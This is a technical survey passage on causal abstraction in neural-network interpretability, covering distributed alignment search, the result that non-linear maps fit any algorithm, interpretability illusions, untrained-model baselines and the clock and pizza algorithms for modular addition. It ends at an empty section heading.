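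The match holds for every base and donor. Write $p$ for $u_1 + u_2$ and $q$ for $u_3 + u_4$. Multiplying out the weights gives

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99(p + q)\big)$$

On binary inputs, $p$ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs, and $q$ does the same for the second pair. The output is 0.01 when exactly one of $p$ and $q$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. Swapping in the donor's $u_1$ and $u_2$ replaces $p$ with the donor's value, just as the swap in the circuit replaces $B_1$.

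But it does not hold for every possible activation. If someone sets $u_1$ and $u_2$ both to 1 while the second pair match, the units are equal, so the alignment map gives $B_1 = 1$ and the circuit gives $C = 1$. But $p$ is now 2, and the network outputs 0.02, which translates to $C = 0$. No input can produce this state, because $u_1$ is positive only when $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, and $u_2$ only when $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore restrict constructive abstraction to values that arise on actual inputs.

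### When no group of neurons fits

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own units as this one does. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that computes the logical AND of two binary inputs. It has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \quad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

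The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose we guess that $h_1$ stores the first input and $h_2$ the second. If so, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the donor, replacing $h_1$ with its value from the donor should change the output to "true". But $h_1$ becomes 0.60 and $h_2$ stays at 0.94, so $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is −0.26 and the output stays "false". The guess therefore fails, even though the network is correct on all ordinary inputs.

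Each hidden unit holds a mixture of the two inputs, because the weights rotate the input vector by 20 degrees. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives two variables, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly. If the experimenter rotates, swaps $Y_1$ and rotates back, the total comes to 0.08 and the answer changes to "true", as it should. The network therefore does implement the algorithm, with variables that lie along directions different from the axes of the individual neurons.

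Geiger, Harding and Icard call such a change of variables a translation. It is one-to-one, so it redescribes the same model without losing information. An algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. They propose that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system.

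Some translations are much stranger than a rotation. The paper's example is a second circuit for the equality task, with intermediate variables $D_1$ and $D_2$. $D_1$ records whether the first pair match, but no other variable uses it, so changing $D_1$ alone does not affect the answer. $D_2$ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies $D_2$. Yet if we define $B_1$ as $D_1$ and $B_2$ as $\mathrm{XNOR}(D_1, D_2)$, a one-to-one change of variables, we get back the original three-gate circuit. Setting $B_1$ to 1 then means fixing $D_1$ at 1 and replacing the function for $D_2$ with one that depends only on the second pair.

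Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that the second circuit runs the first one's algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation lets us fully control the circuit in the algorithm's terms. They add that this description may explain little, and many people would deny that the circuit runs the algorithm at all. If every translation is permitted, the minimal sense excludes very little, because Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any network that solves a task then implements any algorithm for it.

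### Distributed alignment search

Nobody can find the right rotation of a large layer by eye. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds it by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains neural networks. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm and picks one of its intermediate variables, such as "the first pair match". The researcher also picks a layer of the network and the number of dimensions in which to look for the variable.
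2. The method starts with some rotation $R$ of that layer's activations and reserves the chosen number of rotated dimensions, a subspace, for the variable.
3. It runs the network on a base and a donor, rotates both activations, copies the subspace from the donor into the base, rotates back and lets the network finish.
4. It compares the network's output with what the algorithm outputs after the same swap, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference. The network's weights never change.
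5. Once the rotation is learned, the researcher counts how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. This share is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

For one donor, the activation after the swap is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + P_1 R\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{donor}}\big)$$

where $P_1$ keeps only the dimensions reserved for the variable and $P_0$ keeps all the others.

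Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small three-layer networks on hierarchical equality, with random vectors as the objects, until they made no errors. DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer when tested against the algorithm that checks both pairs. A search through groups of neighbouring neurons, with no rotation, reached only 0.60, and the neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. Chance is about 0.50. Without the rotation, a researcher would have concluded that the network does not run the algorithm. The reported accuracies are the best of three runs on the examples used to learn the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated.

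The method can also reject an algorithm that gives all the right answers. One such algorithm stores the identity of the first object and leaves the whole comparison to the last step, but its accuracy in this test never exceeded 0.55 in any layer. Scores also depend on the layer tested. The algorithm that checks both pairs scored at most 0.67 in the second layer and close to chance in the third, presumably because the network had already combined the two results by then.

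In the original method, the researcher has to choose the size of the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learned the size as part of the search, and applied the method to Alpaca, a language model far larger than the equality networks. Researchers still use DAS on language models. For instance, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses it to find how models keep track of pronouns.

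### Approximate abstraction

The equation for exact transformation either holds or fails, and for a large trained network it will nearly always fail somewhere. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction, which measures how far apart the two sides of the equation are. It requires three choices: a measure of similarity between two results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way to combine the similarities into one number. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the version that scores each output 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores.

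They illustrate the definition with addition. Suppose a detailed model adds any two whole numbers, and a simpler one adds only multiples of ten. Rounding 7 and 5 down to the nearest ten gives 0 + 0 = 0, but their sum, 12, rounds down to 10. The simple model is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5. Other definitions of approximate abstraction use the maximum error, which here is 10. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small also looks much better on average than in its worst cases.

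Interchange-intervention accuracy also depends on which interventions are averaged. If the base and the donor are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the measure is just ordinary accuracy. A set of pairs that mostly share the same value of the variable would come close to this, and a model could then score 95% for an algorithm it doesn't run. The informative pairs are those for which the swap would change the algorithm's answer.

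### When an internal state represents something

Besides saying that a network runs an algorithm, researchers often say that some of its activations represent something, for example that $u_3$ and $u_4$ in the hand-built network represent whether the second pair match. Geiger, Harding and Icard, drawing on earlier work by Harding, give three conditions for a state to represent a property in a task. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

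The variable $B_2$ in the XNOR circuit meets all three. It is 1 exactly when the second pair match, and $C$ depends on it. It can also be wrong. If both objects in the second pair are smiling faces and someone sets $B_2$ to 0, the circuit answers as if the faces differed. In the circuit with the strange translation, $D_1$ carries perfect information about the first pair, but nothing uses it. Checking only whether $D_1$ correlates with the property would not reveal that it is unused, but swapping its value between inputs would.

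When the abstraction is only approximate, it can be unclear whether the network has made an error. A network might follow the XNOR circuit except on one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents them. But a second algorithm with this exception built in would match the network perfectly. Under that algorithm, the network makes no mistake at that step, and its internal state represents a slightly odd property, "the same, or this particular pair".

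We can call it a mistake only if we prefer the less accurate algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest reasons to prefer it, for example that the simpler algorithm may predict new cases better, or that the larger system tends to correct the answer. Both reasons concern what happens outside the tested inputs, so interventions on those inputs can't establish them.

### A criterion for two models

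Requiring the small model to be an abstraction of the large one is too strict a test, because the large model would need a counterpart for every activation in the small one, including those that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. The test would work in principle. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that exact transformations can be chained, so if the large model passed, any algorithm that abstracts the small model would also abstract the large one.

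It is enough for both models to match a third thing. Two models share a mechanism if the same algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of each, with both translations drawn from one permitted class, such as rotations of a single layer. Let $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ be the two models, and let $\tau_1$, $\omega_1$, $\tau_2$ and $\omega_2$ be the maps from each to the algorithm. If an intervention $i$ on the first model and an intervention $j$ on the second translate to the same intervention on the algorithm, then applying the exact-transformation condition twice gives

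$$\tau_1(\mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{L}_{1,i})) = \mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega_1(i)}) = \mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega_2(j)}) = \tau_2(\mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{L}_{2,j}))$$

Matching interventions therefore have matching effects in the two models, which is what someone studying the small model hopes to assume about the large one.

The equation does not depend on how many heads, layers or units either model has. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested equality networks with 16 and 32 units per layer against the same algorithm, and the best accuracies were 1.00 and 0.99 respectively. The variables occupied subspaces of different sizes, and no unit in one network had to correspond to a unit in the other. For indirect object identification, the algorithm's intermediate variable could be the repeated name. The base input would be "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the donor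 would be the same sentence with Mary giving the drink. If swapping the variable's subspace makes GPT-2 small output "John" instead of "Mary", and the corresponding swap has the same effect in a larger model, that is evidence that both run the algorithm, even if one uses 26 heads and the other 200.

The equation covers only interventions that can be translated into the algorithm, and ablating a single head usually can't be. Two models could match perfectly on every swap of the repeated name, even if removing one head ruins one model's performance and barely affects the other's. As with Kim's realizers, only predictions that follow from the shared description, here the algorithm, carry over from one model to the other.

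The criterion doesn't determine which algorithm to use. If an algorithm abstracts two models, so does any coarser version of it, down to one that has only an input and an output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat purely behavioural tests as this input-output case. Two models that give the same answers always share that algorithm, so a claim that they share a mechanism means little unless it specifies the intermediate variables.

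Even when the algorithm's variables are named, two models can both match it perfectly while storing different information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested BERT, a 12-layer language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace in layer 9 that behaved, with an accuracy of 1.00, like a variable for whether the first word entails the second. Inside it, they found a smaller subspace that behaved like the identity of one word alone, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two words side by side without yet computing the relation between them. In the equality network, the same search did no better than chance. A small model that stored the relation and a large model that stored the two words could therefore both score 100% against the entailment algorithm.

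Some later methods compare networks without choosing an algorithm. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) maps the activations of two networks directly onto each other and judges the map partly by whether it preserves behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses the theory of causal abstraction to compare what would count as an explanation of each model.

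The test also requires choosing how much error to allow, and errors can add up when two models are compared. Suppose each model matches the algorithm on 90% of the same swaps. If both fail on the same 10%, and in the same way, they agree with each other completely and may both be running a variant of the algorithm. If they fail on different swaps, they disagree with each other on 20%. Each model's accuracy is 90% in both cases, so it is worth comparing the failures too.

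Researchers must also choose the range of inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interventions support claims about how an edit changes a measured behaviour over a set of prompts. It is much harder to establish what the model would have done on one particular prompt under an intervention that nobody carried out. Geiger, Harding and Icard make a similar point using the example of a child who has solved the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the general algorithm, the same steps should work for arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, the variable that seemed to represent sameness represented, at best, sameness among shapes and faces. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located by linear methods helped predict a language model's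 behaviour on altered tasks, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira. This is encouraging for claims about new inputs to the same model, but it does not test whether a claim about one model holds for another.

Finally, the same class of translations may be a less strict test for a large model than for a small one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on randomly initialized, untrained networks, which performed at chance on the equality task. In small networks, the search could not raise the interchange-intervention accuracy. The accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, because a wide layer contains more random structure that a rotation can use. A large target model may therefore score well partly because it is large. Running the same search on an untrained model of the same size would show how much of the score to discount.

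## Why the choice of mapping decides the answer

To show that two models run the same algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment map for each one. A rotation of a layer's activations is one of the simplest maps, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits far more complicated ones. If nothing limits the choice of maps, two models can appear to share a mechanism only because the researcher chose maps that make them match.

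### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Philosophers met this problem long before anyone interpreted language models. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that steps through a limited set of states. For example, an automaton might go through the states A, B, A, B while a rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states, $p_1$ to $p_4$. If we define A as "$p_1$ or $p_3$" and B as "$p_2$ or $p_4$", the rock has gone through the automaton's states in the right order. John Searle made a similar point in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He argued that some pattern of molecular movement in the wall behind him had the same structure as the word processor WordStar, so the wall was running WordStar by the usual definition of computation.

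These mappings cover only what the rock and the wall actually did. An automaton also has rules for states and inputs that never came up, and labelling a rock's states afterwards does not make the rock follow those rules. Causal abstraction should exclude such mappings because it tests a network under interventions and follows Chalmers in requiring separate parts.

### Any algorithm, any network that does the task

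The problem returns all the same. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that someone could list them one after another. Texts are countable, because each is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
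3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation vector makes the remaining layers give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The alignment map may be any one-to-one function of each layer's activations. Interventions may, as before, use only values that arise from actual inputs.

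The proof builds the map layer by layer. In a layer that has to hold one of the algorithm's variables, the map gives each activation vector that the inputs produce its own serial number and encodes that number in every new coordinate. The one coordinate reserved for the variable is then enough to identify the input, and a lookup table converts that coordinate into the value the algorithm would compute. The fifth assumption guarantees that the network's answer is right when there is no intervention.

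Suppose the base input has number 17 and the donor has number 42. After the swap, the reserved coordinate holds 42 and the others still hold 17. No input produces this mixture, so the map does not yet connect it to any activation vector, and we are free to choose one. The two numbers determine the algorithm's answer after the same swap, so we pick a vector that makes the remaining layers give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. Small changes to the vector leave the answer the same, so each answer has uncountably many candidate vectors. There are only countably many mixtures, so each can have its own vector, and the map stays one-to-one.

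In this construction, how the network processes its input hardly matters. Whoever builds the map works out the algorithm's answers in advance and stores them in the map, and the later layers only have to be able to produce each answer.

The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random real-valued weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail, because a model with a large vocabulary may have tokens it can never rank first, but this seems rare. The fifth excludes untrained networks, so the theorem does not apply to them.

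### Untrained models that pass the test

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues searched for maps by gradient descent, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). They compared three kinds of map: groups of individual neurons, rotations, and non-linear maps computed by a reversible neural network, whose input can be recovered from its output.

They began with the hierarchical equality task and a three-layer network with 16 units per layer. With rotations, the algorithm that checks both pairs fitted the first layer well and the third badly, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. With non-linear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit was no longer evidence of where the network keeps its intermediate results. The most complex maps also reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of over 80% (chance is about 50%) on networks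 with random weights.

For indirect object identification (IOI), Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB (John and Mary, then John gives something to Mary) or ABBA. Only the two larger models learn the task, yet a non-linear map fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes. It also fitted the trained 31M and 70M models, though less closely than the untrained ones. They suggest that the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which would make the information in them harder for a map to use.

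By this test, an untrained Pythia-31M shares a mechanism with a fully trained Pythia-410M, because each matches the same algorithm on nearly every interchange intervention.

The results for the 410M model during training depended heavily on the complexity of the map. The model started to learn the task at around step 3,000, but a non-linear map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later. Rotations came close to a perfect fit only when training was complete, and their accuracy followed the model's accuracy on the task.

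Even the non-linear maps sometimes failed. In the equality task, accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. The search could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but could not get above 55% on 1.28 million, so the reversible network was probably too small to store the map that the theorem guarantees. For one of five retrained copies of Pythia-410M, the search found no map that fit, although the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to poor training of the map. In one run on an untrained model, the map's training loss stayed flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then suddenly fell, so anyone who stopped the search at step 5,000 would have reported that the algorithm was absent.

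### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Trouble can arise even without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

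The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and checking whether the rest still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that behave like its variables under interchange interventions. They tested two of the 56 XOR formulas that would fit in a network of this depth, and both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. The usual criteria therefore didn't determine which algorithm the network runs or where it runs.

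Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other logic gates and with layers of two to five neurons. As the layers widened, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so their counts may be reduced too. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

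Each of these explanations needed only a simple map that assigned neurons to variables and divided the neurons' activations into zeros and ones. A change of variables adds still more possibilities. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an abstraction of a network carries over to any one-to-one redescription of it.

The counts also suggest that a match becomes less surprising as the target model grows. If a wider network has hundreds of times as many placements, a search for a particular algorithm has hundreds of times as many chances to succeed. The counts come from toy networks, and nobody has made a comparable count in a language model.

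It is debatable whether a network needs a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. Claims about two models become difficult when the explanations make different predictions. Suppose two explanations fit a small model equally well, but only the first also fits the large model. Someone who found only the second would wrongly conclude that the models have different mechanisms. Someone who found only the first would not know that the small model might behave as the second predicts under an untested ablation.

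A more relaxed response is to accept the theorem and ask only for control. Even a contrived map lets researchers steer the network's answers in the algorithm's terms, on every input the map covers. That is enough for some purposes, but researchers also want to use mechanisms found in small models to predict what nobody has tested in the large one, such as its answers to new inputs or its behaviour after further training. A map that only catalogues old inputs can't predict the answer to a new one.

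### Allowing only rotations

The proof depends on sending each activation vector to a separately chosen point. A rotation cannot do that because it turns all vectors in the same way. Restricting maps to rotations blocks the construction, and the Pythia results suggest that this restriction also helps in practice.

Tests that use rotations can also fail, so passing one is more informative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry in four-digit addition. A successful swap would change exactly one digit of the answer. On problems not used in the search, this happened in 1.6% of cases for one checkpoint and 12.5% for another, even though the size of the subspace could vary during the search.

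The restriction presupposes that models store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which models seem not to, including one of recurrent networks that remember sequences in a non-linear form. If a small model stored an algorithm's variables linearly and a large one stored them non-linearly, a rotation would find the algorithm only in the small model, even though both run it.

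Sutter and colleagues may have seen such a change within a single network. They trained it on a task with two natural algorithms, "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)". In its last two layers, simple maps fit the first algorithm increasingly well early in training and then less well, while non-linear maps kept fitting it almost perfectly. The network may have first stored the variables in a simple form and later in a more complicated one, or it may have stopped using that algorithm while the non-linear maps continued to fit it. Sutter and colleagues leave the question open.

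One compromise is to allow any map but prefer simple ones. Researchers had much the same debate about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. They proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, or plotting its accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on how to trade the two off. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide whether a 99% fit with a two-layer map is better evidence than a 90% fit with a rotation. The simplest map is also not always the most useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, under a map that changes nothing. That map is as simple as possible, but it leaves all the complexity in the algorithm.

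### Testing the map on new names

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, so an obvious remedy is to test maps on inputs that weren't used to find them. Sutter and colleagues always did this, and their untrained models still passed. The test sentences were new, but they contained names that had also appeared in the training sentences.

When the maps were trained and tested on separate sets of names, none worked on the untrained Pythia-410M. On the trained model, non-linear maps still fitted perfectly and rotations fitted fairly well. Of the remedies tried, this one separated the two models most clearly while still allowing non-linear maps. The result suggests that the maps for untrained models had learned facts about particular names, and that the trained model contains something more general that a map can capture.

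The result comes from one model size and one kind of change to the inputs, new names, which leaves the sentence pattern the same. It would be useful to test whether a map that still works with new names also works with the inserted sentence that misleads GPT-2 small. Even if it did, two different algorithms could both generalise well, and the test would not distinguish between them.

### Right answers by an unused route

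A rotation can give the right answers on new inputs and still misrepresent the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 and called it an interpretability illusion. The following three-unit network illustrates the problem. For an input $x$ it computes

$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output depends on $x$ only through $h_3$. Nothing reads $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero. Suppose a search settles on the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ and swaps in the component along it from a donor input $x'$. This adds $(x' - x)/2$ to both units, so the output becomes

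$$y = 2 \cdot \frac{x' - x}{2} + x = x'$$

The swap works for every base and donor, so the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%, as we would expect if the direction held the network's own copy of the input. But the swap works by taking information from a unit that has no effect on the output and using it to activate a normally inactive unit.

In a reply, Wu and colleagues argued that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a method, and that whether they count as errors depends on the definition of causality. They also defended DAS as useful for predicting and controlling models. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is largely about what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to control the toy network can use the direction, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which units to look for in a larger network.

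The swap succeeds by putting the network into a state that no input produces. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), many common interventions do this. It is often harmless, because the unusual part of the state doesn't affect later layers, but it is difficult to tell when it is harmful.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the question testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. A typical planted unit computes

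$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot \tilde{x} - b)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the input to one of the model's MLP blocks, $u$ is a direction and $b$ is slightly larger than $u \cdot \tilde{x}$ on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model behaves as before. If an intervention pushes the activations past the threshold, the unit affects the answer. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to see which successes had depended on them.

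In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". For the three kinds of planted pathway that drive individual units outside their normal range, 81–100% of DAS's successes came mainly through the planted pathways in every model. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are", that share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small, 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46–47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Four models are too few to establish a trend with size, but a method that works on a small model may be less reliable on a larger one.

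Requiring interventions to stay close to natural activations did not solve the problem. On the pronoun task, the successes that used a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A check further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This usually exposed pathways that pushed single neurons out of range. It was much less reliable for pathways that kept every neuron within its range, where only the combination of values was unusual.

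In unmodified models, the check flagged at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that the problem may be uncommon. The rate was much higher only when Liu and Chen kept DAS away from the directions most likely to hold the real signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the remaining successes on the "is" or "are" task then depended on neurons outside their normal range. The low figures are only partly reassuring because, in models with planted pathways, the check caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of the others.

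### Comparing with untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, turns the comparison with untrained networks into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomised networks and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

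If a trained model scores higher than all of 19 untrained copies, $\hat{p}$ is 1/20, or 0.05. With only five copies, $\hat{p}$ cannot be lower than 1/6. If the trained model and all the copies score 100%, as they might with Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps on familiar names, $\hat{p}$ is 1 and the perfect score does not distinguish the trained model from the untrained copies.

The choice of randomised network matters. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, uses as baselines both untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and requires a score above the 95th percentile of those networks' scores. Shuffling the labels instead was far too easy a test, because it destroys the smoothness of the data and so every smooth concept passed.

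If a trained network scores higher than untrained ones, training produced something the map can use, but not necessarily the proposed algorithm. Untrained networks don't always score lower, since the untrained 31M and 70M Pythia models fitted the IOI algorithm better than the trained ones did. A harder comparison would use a trained network that does the same task by a different algorithm. If the map fitted that network equally well, the test could not distinguish the two algorithms.

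### What interchange accuracy leaves out

Interchange-intervention accuracy compares only final outputs. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested it and more than thirty other measures on systems whose correct explanation they knew, such as logic circuits and a simulated gas. They also built six pairs of explanations, each with one correct and one subtly wrong. Interchange-intervention accuracy detected the wrong one in only two pairs.

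Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues' own measure detected all six. It can compare the algorithm's intermediate variables as well as its output, and it overwrites the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If overwriting them changes the result, those parts matter. For an account of IOI in GPT-2 small that mentioned only attention heads, this would mean overwriting the MLP blocks too. But the measure takes the map as given, and they acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

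They also found that the number of interventions needed depends mainly on how often the explanation fails, and hardly at all on the size of the network. If an explanation fails on 1% of interventions, about 300 random interventions give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A large model therefore may not need more interventions than a small one, although each takes more compute.

### What a claimed match should report

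Suppose someone claims that GPT-2 small and a much larger model both solve IOI by detecting the repeated name. Besides the two accuracies, readers would need to know:

1. **The maps allowed.** The class of maps, the layers searched and the size of the subspace should be the same for both models, or the report should justify the difference. Sutter and colleagues swapped half of a layer's dimensions in Pythia, which leaves a map much more freedom than a single direction would.
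2. **A rival algorithm.** At least one other algorithm that gives the same answers, such as one that stores the ABAB or ABBA pattern, should go through the same search. If it scores as high in either model, the result does not favour the repeated name.
3. **New content.** The test should include names and sentence patterns that the search never used, with separate figures for swaps that ought to change the answer.
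4. **Untrained copies.** Each model needs its own, at its own size, with the same search and the same number of training steps for the map.
5. **Repeated runs.** *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that relying on unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. Repetition matters for negative results too, because a search can fail on a model that does run the algorithm.
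6. **The route to the answer.** The report should show whether the swaps push later neurons outside their normal range, and whether disturbing the parts left out of the explanation changes the result.

Untrained copies are easy to make, even of a large model, since anyone who knows the architecture can generate them. Most of the compute goes into repeating the search on each copy. A researcher without enough compute to do that for the large model could still run the controls on several smaller models from the same family and check whether the untrained copies' scores rise with size.

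## Networks that give the same answers by different algorithms

The networks that researchers understand best do arithmetic on small sets of numbers. Researchers can run them on every possible input and have formulas for most of what they compute. Even so, researchers have disagreed for years about whether two networks that make no mistakes run the same algorithm.

### One sum, two ways

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because 13 is one more than a full turn of 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add this way with 59 numbers instead of 12. Some of the networks that got every sum right seemed to use the clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described. Others used an algorithm that Zhong and colleagues named the pizza.

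Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. The network stores each number $a$ as a learned vector, its embedding:

$$\mathbf{E}_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa), \quad w = 2\pi k/p$$

Here $p$ is how many numbers there are, and $k$ is the frequency, a whole number that sets how far apart 0 and 1 are on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, $p$ is 12 and $k$ is 1, so each number is 30 degrees past the one before.

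The clock algorithm adds the two angles, using the identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ the logit $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. For 10 + 3, the embeddings are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The identities combine them into (0.87, 0.5), the position of 1 on the circle. The logit is 1 for the answer 1 and 0.87 for its neighbours, 0 and 2.

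These identities multiply values that come from $a$ by values that come from $b$. Attention can do that, because a head multiplies what it copies by a weight that also depends on the tokens. The pizza algorithm avoids the multiplication. It takes the midpoint of the two embeddings, which lies inside the circle:

$$\mathbf{m} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big)$$

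All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line that is. It can do so with absolute values, each of which takes two ReLU units:

$$u = |m_x| - |m_y|, \quad v = \frac{|m_x + m_y| - |m_x - m_y|}{\sqrt{2}}, \quad \text{logit}(c) = u\cos wc + v\sin wc$$

This works because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. For 10 + 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), so $u$ is 0.183 and $v$ is 0.095. The logit is 0.206 for the answer 1, 0.183 for 0 and 0.174 for 2. The right answer still has the highest logit, but by a much smaller margin. Zhong and colleagues saw more complicated versions of this calculation in their trained networks.

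The pizza algorithm's logit is roughly the clock's logit multiplied by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. That factor is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For example, the midpoints for 10 + 4 and 9 + 3 are both at the centre, so the pizza algorithm gives both sums the same output, although the answers are 2 and 0. Trained networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

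### Telling the two apart

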